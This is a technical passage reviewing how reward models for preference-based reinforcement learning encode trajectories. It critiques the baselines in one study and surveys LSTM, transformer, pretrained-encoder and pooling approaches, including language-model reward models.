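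This is an upper bound, so a method could do better than it guarantees. But Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound for problems with a single action. For every method, there is a problem on which its policy falls short of the best one by at least an amount proportional to √(d/n). In the worst case, the shortfall therefore does depend on d. A reward that gives a feature the same weight at every step is much simpler than that worst case, and a summed model benefits from this because it has only one weight per feature.

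### What the bound leaves out for a fixed pool

The figure of 2.2 million labels comes from counting all 552,960 weights as unknowns. But the differences between the pool's 450 trajectories span at most 449 directions. The labels can only affect the combinations of weights along those directions, so within the pool d is effectively at most 449, and the bound gives about 1,800 labels.

This much smaller number guarantees good predictions only for pairs within the pool. A new trajectory will usually differ from the recorded ones in directions that the labels do not constrain. A concatenated model may therefore predict comparisons within the pool well but rank other trajectories badly. Detecting this requires holding out whole trajectories, because a test on held-out pairs would miss it if their trajectories also appeared in training pairs.

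Errors in directions that the labels barely cover can also lead to a poor policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which the policy that picks the action with the highest learned reward falls at least 0.1 short of the best policy on average, no matter how many labels there are. The error measured on labelled pairs still shrinks as labels are added.

The bound supports using the same weights at every step, which both the summed encoding and per-step scoring do. For linear rewards the two are the same model, so the bound is no reason to sum the features first, or to expect that per-step scoring would have done as badly as the concatenated network.

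### Whether only the encoding differs

The two baselines differ in more than the encoding, although Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write in their appendix that their setup "isolates the effect of the trajectory representation". The baselines do share a pool, a labelling procedure, hidden layers and training settings.

The clearest difference is normalisation, which the researchers apply only to the summed features. This matters for tanh units because they respond to changes only when their input is fairly close to zero. At an input of 3 or −3, the slope is about 0.01, so training barely changes the unit.

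Suppose half of the 552,960 glucose inputs are readings near 140 mg/dL and the other half are close to zero. Initial weights are commonly drawn at random between −1/√m and 1/√m, where m is the number of inputs. The input to each tanh unit then has a standard deviation of about 57, and only about 4% of units receive an input between −3 and 3. The output of around 61 of the 64 units would barely change with the input before training begins. With glucose inputs between 0 and 1, the standard deviation would be at most about 0.6, and nearly all units would respond.

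The severity of this problem depends on each simulator's units of measurement and on the starting weights, which the researchers don't report. Population fractions, for instance, are already between 0 and 1. The summed features had to be rescaled somehow, since 5,760 readings of 140 add up to more than 800,000. But a network that starts with most of its hidden units in the flat part of their activation function could perform worse than the summed network even if concatenation did no harm.

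Using the same learning rate for both networks also favours the smaller one. In its first steps, Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. With 96 inputs that average 0.5, one step at a rate of 0.001 can change the input to a tanh unit by up to 0.048. With 552,960 such inputs, the change can reach 276. A fair comparison would therefore need a separate learning rate for each encoding, as well as normalised concatenated features. Each encoding probably also needs its own penalty on large weights, because the larger network can memorise labels more easily.

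The main text and the appendix disagree on whether Offline-RLHF scores single transitions or whole trajectories, which also affects how its poor result can be explained. The appendix is more specific and probably correct. If the main text were correct, the network would have the same 10,433 parameters as the summed one in the glucose task, so the number of weights could not explain the poor result. A more plausible reason would then be the difficulty of working out which steps led to a trajectory's label, which the researchers suggest summing may avoid.

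If the appendix is right, the study has no baseline that uses per-step scoring, which is a serious gap because Christiano and colleagues and the OPRL method of Shin and colleagues both learn rewards that way. The experiment supports the conclusion that EARS needs far fewer labels than a network with separate weights for every step, a design few people would choose for a trajectory of 5,760 steps. The name "Offline-RLHF" could mislead a reader into extending that conclusion to the usual way of learning from stored comparisons.

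Unequal trajectory lengths are another possible problem for the concatenated network. A glucose run can end early if the patient dies. The appendix gives an input size that depends on the trajectory's length but does not describe any padding or cutting. If some runs were shorter, how the missing steps were handled could have affected the result. For example, padding with zeros would make an early death very easy to detect, because a long stretch of the input would be blank.

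The size of the pool is unclear too. The appendix describes a fixed dataset of 450 trajectories, but the same paragraph describes drawing pairs from a dataset of 900. Perhaps there were 450 for each of the two true rewards. Both baselines use the same pool, so its size does not directly favour either, but 450 trajectories give 101,025 different pairs and 900 give 404,550. A larger pool should help the concatenated network more, because more of its weights would affect the predicted labels.

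The way the pool was built may also help the summed network. Trajectories from early in training are worse in many ways at once than later ones. In the epidemic, for example, a better policy might have both fewer critical cases and fewer changes of stage. A model that cannot detect the changes could then rank most trajectories correctly from the critical cases alone. The 500 test trajectories also come from saved copies of a policy trained on the true reward, so the test would rarely expose this shortcut.

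### The comparison with EARS

EARS differs from the summed baseline in its trajectories, features, choice of pairs and linear reward. Its labels also come from a substitute reward, because the true reward can only be calculated from real transitions, which an invented trajectory doesn't have. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted this substitute, which scores feature totals, to the true ranking of the same 500 trajectories on which they calculate TAC.

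As a result, the labels for EARS contain information about the test that the baselines' labels do not. The substitute has to reduce the true ranking to a function of EARS's features, and EARS then learns from that function. This could make EARS look better than it would with labels from people, whose preferences may not fit its features as well. A substitute was necessary, but the researchers could have fitted it to a separate set of trajectories. The problem does not affect the comparison between summed and concatenated inputs.

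The labels may also differ in noise. For EARS, the researchers rescaled the substitute so that the average preference probability was 0.9. They do not describe any rescaling for the baselines. Without it, the glucose labels would have almost no noise. Over a full run, a patient who stays at 100 mg/dL has a return about 33,000 lower than one who stays at 139, and under the Bradley-Terry model a difference that large gives a preference probability of almost exactly 1.

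### Runs that would separate the causes

A few more runs on the same pool could show how much of the gap comes from each difference. Every run should use labels for the same pairs, and the learning rate and weight penalty should be chosen separately for each network, using trajectories that appear in neither training nor testing.

| Run | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Concatenated steps, each feature scaled by its range over single steps | How much of the gap comes from missing normalisation? |
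| Per-step scoring with the same scaling | Is it enough to share weights across steps? |
| Totals over blocks of steps | How does the result change with the number of inputs? |
| Concatenated steps, shuffled separately in each trajectory | Does the network use the timing of events? |

Each feature in the concatenated encoding should be scaled using the same range at every step. If each step had its own range, the same blood glucose reading could become 0.2 at one step and 0.7 at the next, which would add another difference between the summed and concatenated encodings.

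The most important missing run is per-step scoring, where a shared network scores each step and the scores are then added. With two layers of 64 units, this network has exactly as many parameters as the summed network, and the only difference is that the addition comes after the network instead of before it. If it matches the summed network, the poor result of Offline-RLHF comes from its separate weights or its training. If it does worse even after tuning, summing the features first is itself an advantage on these tasks. It could also do better, since a network that scores single steps can learn that a reading of 60 mg/dL is dangerous, while high readings may offset a low one in a total.

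The runs with blocks would test encodings between the summed and concatenated ones. The 192 steps of an epidemic run can be split into 1, 4, 16, 64 or 192 equal blocks, with the features summed inside each block. One block gives the summed encoding, and 192 blocks give the concatenated one. These encodings have 312, 1,248, 4,992, 19,968 and 59,904 inputs, respectively. If TAC fell steadily as the number of blocks increased, that would suggest that the number of inputs causes the drop. A peak at 4 or 16 blocks would mean that some information about timing is worth the extra labels it requires.

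Shuffling the steps keeps the features of every transition but removes their order. If the concatenated network does equally well on shuffled trajectories, it was not using the timing that its large input preserves. The shuffled trajectories should keep their original labels, because the true return depends on the real transitions, which shuffling the features does not change.

The natural way to measure what EARS gains from invented pairs is to compare it with a linear reward fitted to its designed features on random pairs from the real pool. The labels for both should come from the same substitute reward, fitted to trajectories outside the test set. A further run that chooses the real pairs by disagreement would show how much EARS gains from its choice of questions. These runs can reuse the existing simulators and true rewards, so the additional labels would cost nothing.

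## Networks that read the sequence and encodings learned without labels

A concatenated encoding keeps the order of events but needs separate weights for every step. A recurrent network also keeps the order, but it processes the steps in turn using the same weights, carrying a short vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. With 96 features per step and 64 hidden units, the common LSTM (long short-term memory) design has about 41,000 weights, however long the trajectory is. The first layer for the concatenated glucose trajectories had 35.4 million weights.

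The hidden state can hold whatever the preference depends on, such as the previous lockdown stage, the insulin given so far or the highest share of critical cases. Nobody has to specify these quantities in advance, but the network has to learn them from the labels.

### A reward with a memory

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, write the label of a trajectory as

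G = sum over t of R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), with h_{t+1} = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t)

where h is the hidden state and δ is the rule that updates it. The approach comes from multiple instance learning, in which one label applies to a whole bag of items and the model has to work out what each item contributed. Here the bag is a trajectory, with its steps kept in order. The labels in this study were returns rather than comparisons, so training minimised the squared error between the labelled and the predicted return.

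Early and colleagues compared three LSTM designs that assign a reward to each step. The first reads the whole trajectory and predicts its return from the final hidden state. Its reward for step t is the return predicted after step t minus the return predicted after step t − 1. The second outputs a reward at every step and adds these up, so training acts on the rewards themselves. The third also passes the current step's features directly to the output layer, which leaves the hidden state free to store the past.

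One of their tasks is a small navigation problem called Key. An agent earns rewards in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key from another zone, but the recorded state contains only its position. The table gives mean squared errors on test trajectories, averaged over ten repeats.

| Model | Error in return | Error in reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step scoring | 7.764 | 0.011 |
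| LSTM, differences of predicted returns | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| LSTM, reward at every step | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| The same, with current features passed on | 0.391 | 0.001 |

Taking differences between successive scores turns any trajectory score into step rewards, but the table shows how poor those rewards can be when the score is learned. The first LSTM predicted returns as well as any model, yet its rewards were hardly better than those from per-step scoring. It had received no training signal about incomplete trajectories.

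The third design also tolerated errors in the labels. Early and colleagues swapped labels between trajectories at random, and in nearly all cases this design did better than per-step scoring with perfect labels until they had swapped at least 30%. However, all labels came from known reward functions. The researchers limited the hidden state to two numbers because they knew two would be enough, but the right size is unknown when the labels come from real people.

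A policy trained on such a reward also needs the memory, because an agent at a given position should go to the treasure if it has the key and fetch the key first if it doesn't. Early and colleagues therefore added the LSTM's hidden state to the policy's input. Agents trained on the true reward without this extra information did poorly. In a modified lunar lander task, where the lander had to rest on the pad for 50 steps and then take off and hover, only agents trained with the third design reliably learned to hover. They even did better than agents given the true reward and the true hidden state.

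These agents could act in the environment during training. On a fixed pool, one can run the trained LSTM over each recording from its beginning and store the hidden state with every transition. If the run started in the middle, the hidden state would not include the key that the agent collected earlier.

### Attention to the past and to the whole clip

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, uses attention instead of a hidden state passed from step to step. Attention computes each step's output as a weighted mixture of information from other steps. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) uses attention twice, first to calculate a reward for each step and then to weight those rewards.

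For a clip of H steps, the method works as follows:

1. A causal transformer, in which each step can draw only on itself and earlier steps, turns steps 1 to t into a vector x_t.
2. Three linear maps turn x_t into a query q_t, a key k_t and a single number r_t, which is the reward.
3. A second attention layer compares every query with every key, including those of later steps, and calculates the weight of step t as

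w_t = (1/H) · sum over i of [ exp(q_i · k_t) / sum over j of exp(q_i · k_j) ]

4. The weighted sum of rewards replaces the plain sum in the Bradley-Terry model:

S = w_1 r_1 + … + w_H r_H

The reward r_t therefore depends on the past, while the weight w_t depends on the whole clip. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so S is a weighted average of the rewards. If all weights are equal and r_t depends only on the current step, S is the ordinary sum of per-step rewards divided by the number of steps.

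The weights let a brief event dominate a judgement. For example, a four-step clip A might have rewards of 2, 2, 2 and −4, where the last step is a fall, while the rewards in clip B are all 0. With equal weights, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0, so the model would predict that A is preferred. If the fall has a weight of 0.7 and the other steps 0.1 each, A scores 0.6 − 2.8 = −2.2, and the predicted probability that B is preferred is 0.90. In an AntMaze example, Kim and colleagues found that the weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over.

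However, policy training does not use the weights. To label a transition in the pool, the method feeds the transformer the last H steps and uses r_t alone as the reward. In the example, training on the sum of these rewards would favour A, with a return of 2, over B, with a return of 0, although the model correctly predicts that people prefer B. A test of predicted preferences would not detect this reversal, because the predictions use the weights. Kim and colleagues suggest using the weights in reinforcement learning as future work. This is not straightforward, because a step's weight also depends on the steps after it, so the same transition can have different weights in overlapping clips.

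In Kim and colleagues' main experiments, the policy also received only the current state, without the history on which the reward depends. Adding the reward predicted for the previous step as an input lowered the average AntMaze score from 49.4 to 37.8. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to a training algorithm tuned for problems without memory. The added input is also a single number, which summarizes the past much less well than the LSTM state that Early and colleagues passed to their agents.

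The 100-step clips impose another restriction, because the reward cannot depend on anything that happened more than 99 steps earlier. In the 5,760-step glucose task, a 100-step window would miss nearly all the doses that count toward a limit on total insulin. A longer window takes more computation because the attention layers compare all pairs of steps, which means 10,000 pairs for 100 steps and about 33 million for 5,760.

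### The comparison on human labels

Kim and colleagues compared their transformer with per-step scoring and with the LSTM of Early and colleagues, which they retrained on comparisons. They labelled the pairs themselves, 100 to 1,000 per dataset, by watching three-second clips. They then trained the policies with implicit Q-learning, an offline algorithm, and repeated the experiment with labels calculated from the benchmark's own reward.

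The next table gives scores averaged over eight runs. Robosuite is a set of robot-arm tasks, scored by success rate in percent. On the other tasks, a score of 100 means expert performance. Locomotion covers two Hopper and two Walker2d datasets.

| Tasks | Labels | Per-step | LSTM | Transformer | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| AntMaze | Calculated | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
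| Locomotion | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Locomotion | Calculated | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| Robosuite | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |
| Robosuite | Calculated | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 | 78.6 |

On AntMaze with human labels, the transformer scored more than twice as high as per-step scoring. Kim and colleagues explain this by saying that when people judge clips, earlier events influence how they see later ones, and some moments matter more than others. This explanation is incomplete, because the transformer kept about four fifths of its AntMaze lead with calculated labels. Those labels follow the sum of a reward that depends only on the current step, which is exactly what per-step scoring assumes. On one of the four AntMaze datasets, per-step scoring reached 4.3 with calculated labels and the transformer reached 68.1.

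In these cases, there was a per-step reward that explained all the labels, so the per-step network either failed to find it or found one that was difficult to train a policy on. Kim and colleagues suggest that the transformer's use of history produces a reward that guides the policy better. Differences in training may also have contributed. The transformer was trained with dropout, a penalty on large weights and a changing learning rate, while the appendix lists only two layers of 256 units and a fixed learning rate for the per-step network.

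Most of the locomotion gap comes from one dataset. On Hopper-medium-replay with human labels, per-step scoring averaged 11.6, with a standard deviation of 30.3 between runs, while the transformer averaged 84.5. Over the other three datasets, per-step scoring averaged 79.4 and the transformer 83.5.

The study's strongest evidence that memory helps comes from a different task, in which the Hopper robot should complete two backflips in one jump. The state does not record how many rotations the robot has made. With 300 human labels, an agent trained on the transformer's reward learned the double backflip, but one trained on a per-step reward did not. Training was online, so the labels covered the agent's behaviour as it changed.

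### A later re-run

In *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) retrained both kinds of reward model on the same human labels for the four locomotion datasets, averaging results over five runs. They found that choices such as how to normalise the learned reward could change the results considerably.

| Dataset | Per-step, 2023 | Per-step, 2024 | Transformer, 2023 | Transformer, 2024 |
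|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium-replay | 11.6 | 64.3 | 84.5 | 77.4 |
| Hopper-medium-expert | 57.8 | 86.3 | 69.0 | 78.7 |
| Walker2d-medium-replay | 72.1 | 69.5 | 71.3 | 64.0 |
| Walker2d-medium-expert | 108.3 | 90.8 | 110.1 | 102.2 |
| Average | 62.4 | 77.7 | 83.7 | 80.6 |

The gap between the averages shrank from 21 points to 3, and per-step scoring did better on two of the four datasets. Standard deviations between runs were as high as 28 points, so a difference of 3 is not evidence that either model is better.

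The policy training had changed too. Policies trained with the true reward averaged 84.4 across the four datasets in 2023 and 99.7 in 2024. The transformer had almost matched the true reward in 2023, but it scored 19 points below it in the re-run. Normalisation could plausibly explain part of the change on Hopper. Kim and colleagues' formula subtracts the same constant from every learned reward, and in a task where a fall ends the run, that constant affects whether staying upright increases the total reward.

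Gao and colleagues did not repeat the AntMaze experiments, where the original gap was largest. They also re-ran Inverse Preference Learning, a 2023 method that trains a policy from comparisons without a separate reward model. It averaged 68.1 on the locomotion datasets, compared with 79.1 in the original paper. Many of the differences that papers report between methods are no larger than this 11-point difference between implementations.

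For an archive with a few hundred labels, a well-tuned per-step network is therefore a serious alternative to the transformer, unless the preference clearly depends on something the state does not record. In that case, adding the missing quantity to the state, as with the running insulin total, may be simpler than using a transformer, and it also makes the quantity available to the policy.

### Rewards that depend on what happens next

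The methods described so far learn their encoding from the labelled clips. Most pools contain far more unlabelled behaviour, which can be used to train part of the model before anyone compares any clips. Gao and colleagues use it to train that part to predict what tends to follow each action.

Their motivating example is a gamble in which a risky action leads to a good state 10% of the time and to a bad state otherwise, while a safe action always leads to a neutral state. In their small labelled dataset, the risky action appears five times and leads to the good state three times. A per-step model can fit the labels by crediting these wins to either the risky action or the good state. It predicted every label correctly in all 500 training runs, but in almost half of them it gave the risky action a higher reward than the safe one.

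This does not always lead to a bad policy. Suppose the learned rewards are 1 for the risky action, 2 for the good state, −4 for the bad state and 0 for everything else. These rewards fit all the labels, and the risky action still has an expected return of 1 + 0.2 − 3.6 = −2.4, so a policy trained on them would choose the safe action. But the training algorithm needs enough recordings of the bad state to estimate how often it follows the risky action.

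Hindsight Preference Learning, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, separates how good an outcome is from how often it occurs:

1. On the unlabelled pool, train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses the next k steps after (s, a) into a short vector z and reconstructs them from it.
2. On the labelled pairs, train a reward r(s, a, z) with the Bradley-Terry loss, where z comes from the steps that actually followed.
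3. To label a transition in the pool, draw several values of z that are plausible after (s, a) and average the rewards.

If the risky action has a reward of 1 when the good state follows and −1 when the bad state follows, step 3 gives it 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The two rewards come from the labels and the frequencies from the pool, so it no longer matters that wins are overrepresented among the labelled clips. In the 500 runs, this method consistently ranked the safe action higher.

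The autoencoder in step 1 maximises

E[ log p(future | s, a, z) ] − KL( q(z | s, a, future) ‖ f(z | s, a) )

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction of the future. The second penalizes the distance between q, the distribution of z when the future is known, and f, a prediction of z from the current state and action alone. The penalty matters because step 3 has to draw z from f.

With the human labels for the locomotion tasks, the method averaged 90.0, about nine points above the transformer in the same re-run. On a task where a robot hand repositions a pen, with recordings of people as the data, it scored 70.9, compared with 14.1 for per-step scoring and 11.2 for the transformer. Imitating the preferred clips, which uses no reward, scored 36.4, higher than both older reward models. Gao and colleagues also varied the number of labels, and their method beat per-step scoring at every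 number they tested.

Longer futures improved the results up to a point, after which performance fluctuated and fell. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of compressing a long future accurately. The compression also tends to preserve whatever contributes most to the reconstruction error. A brief dip in blood glucose may matter a lot to a doctor but hardly affect how well the decoder reproduces the next 50 steps. If z does not record the dip, the reward for an earlier dose cannot depend on it.

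The frequencies in step 3 also come from the behaviour in the pool. If past controllers usually made a mistake after tightening the lockdown, the averaged reward will penalise the tightening, even though a better controller could have avoided the mistake.

### Features that predict the next state

Unlabelled transitions can also be used to learn features for per-step scoring. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022) introduces REED, which computes the reward as a linear function of a learned vector for the state and action. REED also trains this vector to predict the next state. This task needs no labels, so it can use every recorded transition.

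The prediction concerns a learned summary of the next state rather than its raw values. Metcalf and colleagues tried two training objectives. SimSiam maximises the cosine similarity between the predicted and the actual summary:

loss = −cos(predicted, actual)

A constant summary would minimize this loss, because the network could predict it perfectly. The representation would then have collapsed, and every transition would get the same reward. The contrastive objective trains the network to pick out the true next state among many candidates, which is impossible if all summaries are equal.

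The next table shows the results of adding REED to PEBBLE, an online method that retrains its reward model as the policy learns. Each score is a fraction of what a policy trained on the true reward achieved, averaged over ten runs with simulated labels.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | With SimSiam | With contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Walker-walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
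| Quadruped-walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah-run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah-run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Button press | 2,500 | 0.37 | Collapsed | 0.49 |
| Button press | 10,000 | 0.66 | Collapsed | 0.65 |

The gains are largest when labels are scarce. On Walker-walk, the contrastive version reached 0.78 with 100 labels, slightly more than PEBBLE alone with 500. With PrefPPO, another online method, the gains were smaller, and on Cheetah-run with 50 labels both versions of REED did slightly worse than the original.

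REED was not tested on a fixed pool, and in an online loop its feature network keeps receiving transitions from the current policy. A similar method, PREC (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*), trains an encoder on a fixed pool to predict the change s_{t+1} − s_t from the state and action. PREC then freezes the encoder and trains several small reward networks on its output, one for each group of users with similar tastes.

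The researchers replaced the pretrained encoder with an ordinary network in tests with 30 simulated users, who rated single clips as good or bad. Average user satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.77 to 0.64 for Hopper and from 0.58 to 0.51 for Walker2d, but only from 0.80 to 0.78 for HalfCheetah. The benefit of pretraining therefore varied widely across the three tasks, with the same number of labels or fewer per user.

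The researchers note that unlabelled data doesn't specify which features an encoder should preserve. This depends on the training objective, which can lead the encoder to discard something people care about in several ways. In PREC, a quantity that stays constant during a run, such as a patient's age, always has a change of zero, so the encoder can ignore it and still predict perfectly unless it affects other variables. If a doctor wanted stricter glucose limits for children, the frozen features could not explain the doctor's labels.

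An encoder can also lose small variations. If it minimises squared error on raw values, a variable that varies by 0.002 contributes 250,000 times less to the loss than one that varies by 1. In the epidemic, the infected share moves within a range this narrow when the political penalty applies. Rescaling each variable before training reduces this problem. In REED, the network also learns the summary that it has to predict, and keeping random events in that summary raises the loss because they can't be predicted from the previous state.

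As with any fixed encoding, more labels cannot restore information that a frozen encoder has discarded. Training a simple model to predict each quantity of interest from the encoder's output can reveal such losses before any labels are collected. If the model can't recover a patient's age or the infected share, that variable can go directly into the reward model alongside the learned features.

### Features that predict where a policy will go

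The next state shows only the immediate effect of an action. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses features based on the successor measure, which describes how often a policy will visit each state in the future. The measure weights a visit t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. If γ = 0.9 and a policy reaches a state after two steps and stays there, the measure for that state is 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 + …, or 8.1.

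Multiplying the measure of each state by its reward and adding up the products gives the expected discounted return. The measure itself involves no reward, so a network can learn it from unlabelled transitions. Yang and colleagues start from an existing method that approximates it by a product of two learned vectors:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′)

F(s, a, z) describes where a policy goes after taking action a in state s, and z selects the policy from a large family. B(s′) describes a state s′ that the policy visits. The method trains F, B and the policies together. One loss makes the predictions for successive steps consistent, and another keeps the entries of B uncorrelated and of equal size over the pool, so that they don't all encode the same thing.

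If the reward is known, z is the average of B(s) multiplied by the reward of s over the pool, and the matching policy is available without further training. With comparisons, Yang and colleagues search for z instead. They average B over the steps of each clip and choose the z that minimises

loss = −log [ e^sim(z, B(preferred)) / ( e^sim(z, B(preferred)) + e^sim(z, B(rejected)) ) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity. They describe this as learning without a reward model, but in their derivation the reward of a state is a weighted sum of the entries of B, and z supplies the weights. The encoding is therefore a summed encoding with a linear score, divided by the number of steps, in which the features come from the pool rather than from a designer. This explains how it can save labels, since the labels have to determine only a few hundred numbers. It also means that the score ignores the order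 of the steps.

Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so the two scores in the loss differ by at most 2 and the predicted probability cannot exceed about 0.88. The model therefore cannot match the near-certainty that people have about some pairs. This may not matter much for choosing a policy, which depends only on the direction of z.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on recordings of undirected exploration, partly because Li and colleagues had shown that wrong rewards can produce good results on the D4RL datasets. A program labeled 2,000 pairs per task. In one version, they froze F and B and searched only for z. In another, called fine-tuning, they also used the labels to adjust B and continued training on the pool around the current z. The table gives average returns over four tasks in each domain.

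| Domain | Best earlier method | Frozen features | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with a separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 622 | 537 |
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 | 601 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 | 714 |
| PointMass | 338 | 69 | 571 | not reported |

(The 424 for Cheetah is the mean of the four task scores. The average that the paper prints, 344.7, doesn't match them.)

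The last column shows a variant that uses the same pretraining but takes its reward from an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. This variant beats the best earlier method in all three domains for which Yang and colleagues report it. On Cheetah, its lead over the best earlier method is nearly three quarters as large as the fine-tuned method's lead. Much of the improvement therefore comes from pretraining and policy training on the pool, and less from the new way of using comparisons.

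On the Quadruped tasks, cutting the number of pairs from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by about 10%. The method also worked with human labels. On the recordings of people moving a pen, it scored 70.2, compared with 76.3 for DPPO, which trains a policy directly from preferences. On a second pen dataset, it scored 89.0, compared with 75.1 for DPPO.

In PointMass, where a point has to reach a corner of a square, the version with frozen features scored far below OPRL, the best earlier method on this domain, even with all 2,000 labels. The fine-tuned version reached 571 with the same number of labels. Yang and colleagues explain that pretraining prepares the features for many possible tasks, so the z that fits the labels may lie far from the vectors of the labelled clips. Fine-tuning brings them closer together.

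For the bottom-right corner, even the fine-tuned version scored only 6. The recordings rarely covered that area, and short clips contained little information about it. In a related experiment, the original method scored only 236 for that corner with true rewards instead of comparisons, so better labels alone would probably not fix this.

What B discards depends on which states the policies visit. If they reach two states about equally often from everywhere, fitting the measure barely requires B to distinguish them, even if a labeller considers one much worse. In the experiments, B also depended only on the state. Unless the state records the insulin dose, a labeller's dislike of large doses can affect such a model only through the doses' effects on later states. Including the action as an input to B would avoid this particular loss.

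### Similarity to preferred behaviour

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) also uses a contrastive loss, but trains the encoder on the labelled clips rather than the unlabelled pool. Its method, SARA, puts all preferred clips in one set and all rejected clips in another. A transformer encodes random subsets of both, and training makes vectors from the same set more similar and vectors from different sets less similar. SARA then represents the preferred set as a single vector, and the reward at each step is the similarity between that vector and the encoded trajectory.

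The Bradley-Terry model fits each comparison separately, and Rajaram and colleagues argue that this makes it sensitive to wrong labels. SARA learns what the preferred clips have in common, so a few mislabeled clips have less influence. With 20% of labels wrong, its policies scored 31% higher on average than those of competing methods. SARA can also learn from a set of good examples without any pairs. A reward it learned for the one-legged Hopper could be used for the two-legged Walker2d.

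A drawback of SARA is that it discards the record of which clips people compared with each other. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, then B belongs to both sets, and the order of the three clips is preserved only to the extent that B lies between the others. This matters less with many random pairs, because a clip better than 60% of the pool will be in the preferred set about 60% of the time. But if each clip is compared only once, a mediocre clip counts as preferred if it was paired with a terrible one.

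Similarity may also stop rising when behaviour becomes better than the examples. If the preferred clips show a robot running at 3 metres per second, a run at 5 may be less similar to them, even if every label favoured the faster robot. T-REX could exceed its best recordings because its learned reward kept increasing in the direction of the ranking. SARA's reward has no such direction built in, so it suits preferences for a recognisable style better than preferences for maximising a quantity such as speed.

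## Language-model responses and agent records as trajectories

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The response is a trajectory in which each token is an action and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. A stored dataset of preferred and rejected responses is therefore a fixed pool of trajectories, and a reward model for text also needs an encoding of each response.

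### Scoring the last token

The usual reward model for text starts from a pretrained transformer, which turns the T tokens of a response into T hidden vectors, h_1 to h_T, often with several thousand entries each. A linear layer converts the last of these vectors into the score:

score = w · h_T + b

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the default design. If the response is padded to a fixed length, the code takes the last non-padding token. Under causal attention, each vector depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so h_T is the only vector that can reflect the whole response. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) calls h_T the preference representation. Responses of 20 and 2,000 tokens both become one vector of the same size.

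This model scores finished responses, so it is a trajectory ranker. It can still train a policy, because the state at the last token contains the entire text. Its score can serve as the reward for the last token, with zero for the others. Assigning the score this way in the epidemic would not give a Markovian reward, because the state at step 192 does not record the earlier steps.

One alternative is to score every token and add the scores, and another is to average the hidden vectors before the linear layer. Apart from the constant b, these differ only by a factor of T:

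sum = w · h_1 + … + w · h_T

average = (w · h_1 + … + w · h_T) / T

If the final layer is linear, averaging the vectors is therefore the same as averaging token scores. Both averages depend on token order, unlike summed features, because each vector depends on the tokens before it. But the vector at the first response token counts as much as the vector at the last, even though it reflects only the prompt and that token.

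### Experiments that change only the pooling

Pooling is the rule for combining hidden vectors. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) compares using the last token's vector with averaging the vectors in a best-of-N test, where a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses under the paper's two measures, SG and MJ.

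| Prompts | No selection (SG / MJ) | Last token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 32.5 / 56.6 | 18.7 / 35.7 | 31.6 / 59.0 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 31.9 / 22.2 | 22.1 / 13.4 | 21.5 / 16.7 |
| Salad-Bench | 35.2 / 68.3 | 17.7 / 43.4 | 43.4 / 77.3 |
| Real-Toxic-Prompts | 16.4 / 65.9 | 9.5 / 42.3 | 13.2 / 53.5 |

The last token did better than the average in seven of the eight comparisons. In three of them, selecting by the average was worse than not selecting. The paper's speculative explanation is that averaging mixes in too much irrelevant information.

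Two other experiments vary the pooling in models that do not learn from preferences. *Silence the Judge* (2026) rewards a reasoning model according to how the hidden vectors of its solutions cluster. Using the last token instead of the average raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.9 points at three model sizes. A weighted average over hand-picked key tokens did worse than the plain average at every size. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) predicts a model's expected success from its own hidden vectors, averaged over the last few tokens. The correlation with the true value was 0.82 for 5 tokens and 0.83 for 10 or 15. A short average near the end therefore seems harmless, but this result does not show whether the same is true of an average over the whole text.

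*AdaJudge* (2026) argues that no single pooling rule suits every prompt. The last token may matter most for the correctness of a calculation, while style is spread over the whole answer and an offensive phrase can occur anywhere. Its model computes three scores, from the last token, the average and an attention-weighted average, and weights them according to the prompt. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) uses only the last token, arguing that it already summarises the response.

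The evidence for this widely used design is thin. Only the safety experiment compares pooling rules for a standard reward model, and it uses just one base model.

### Length bias

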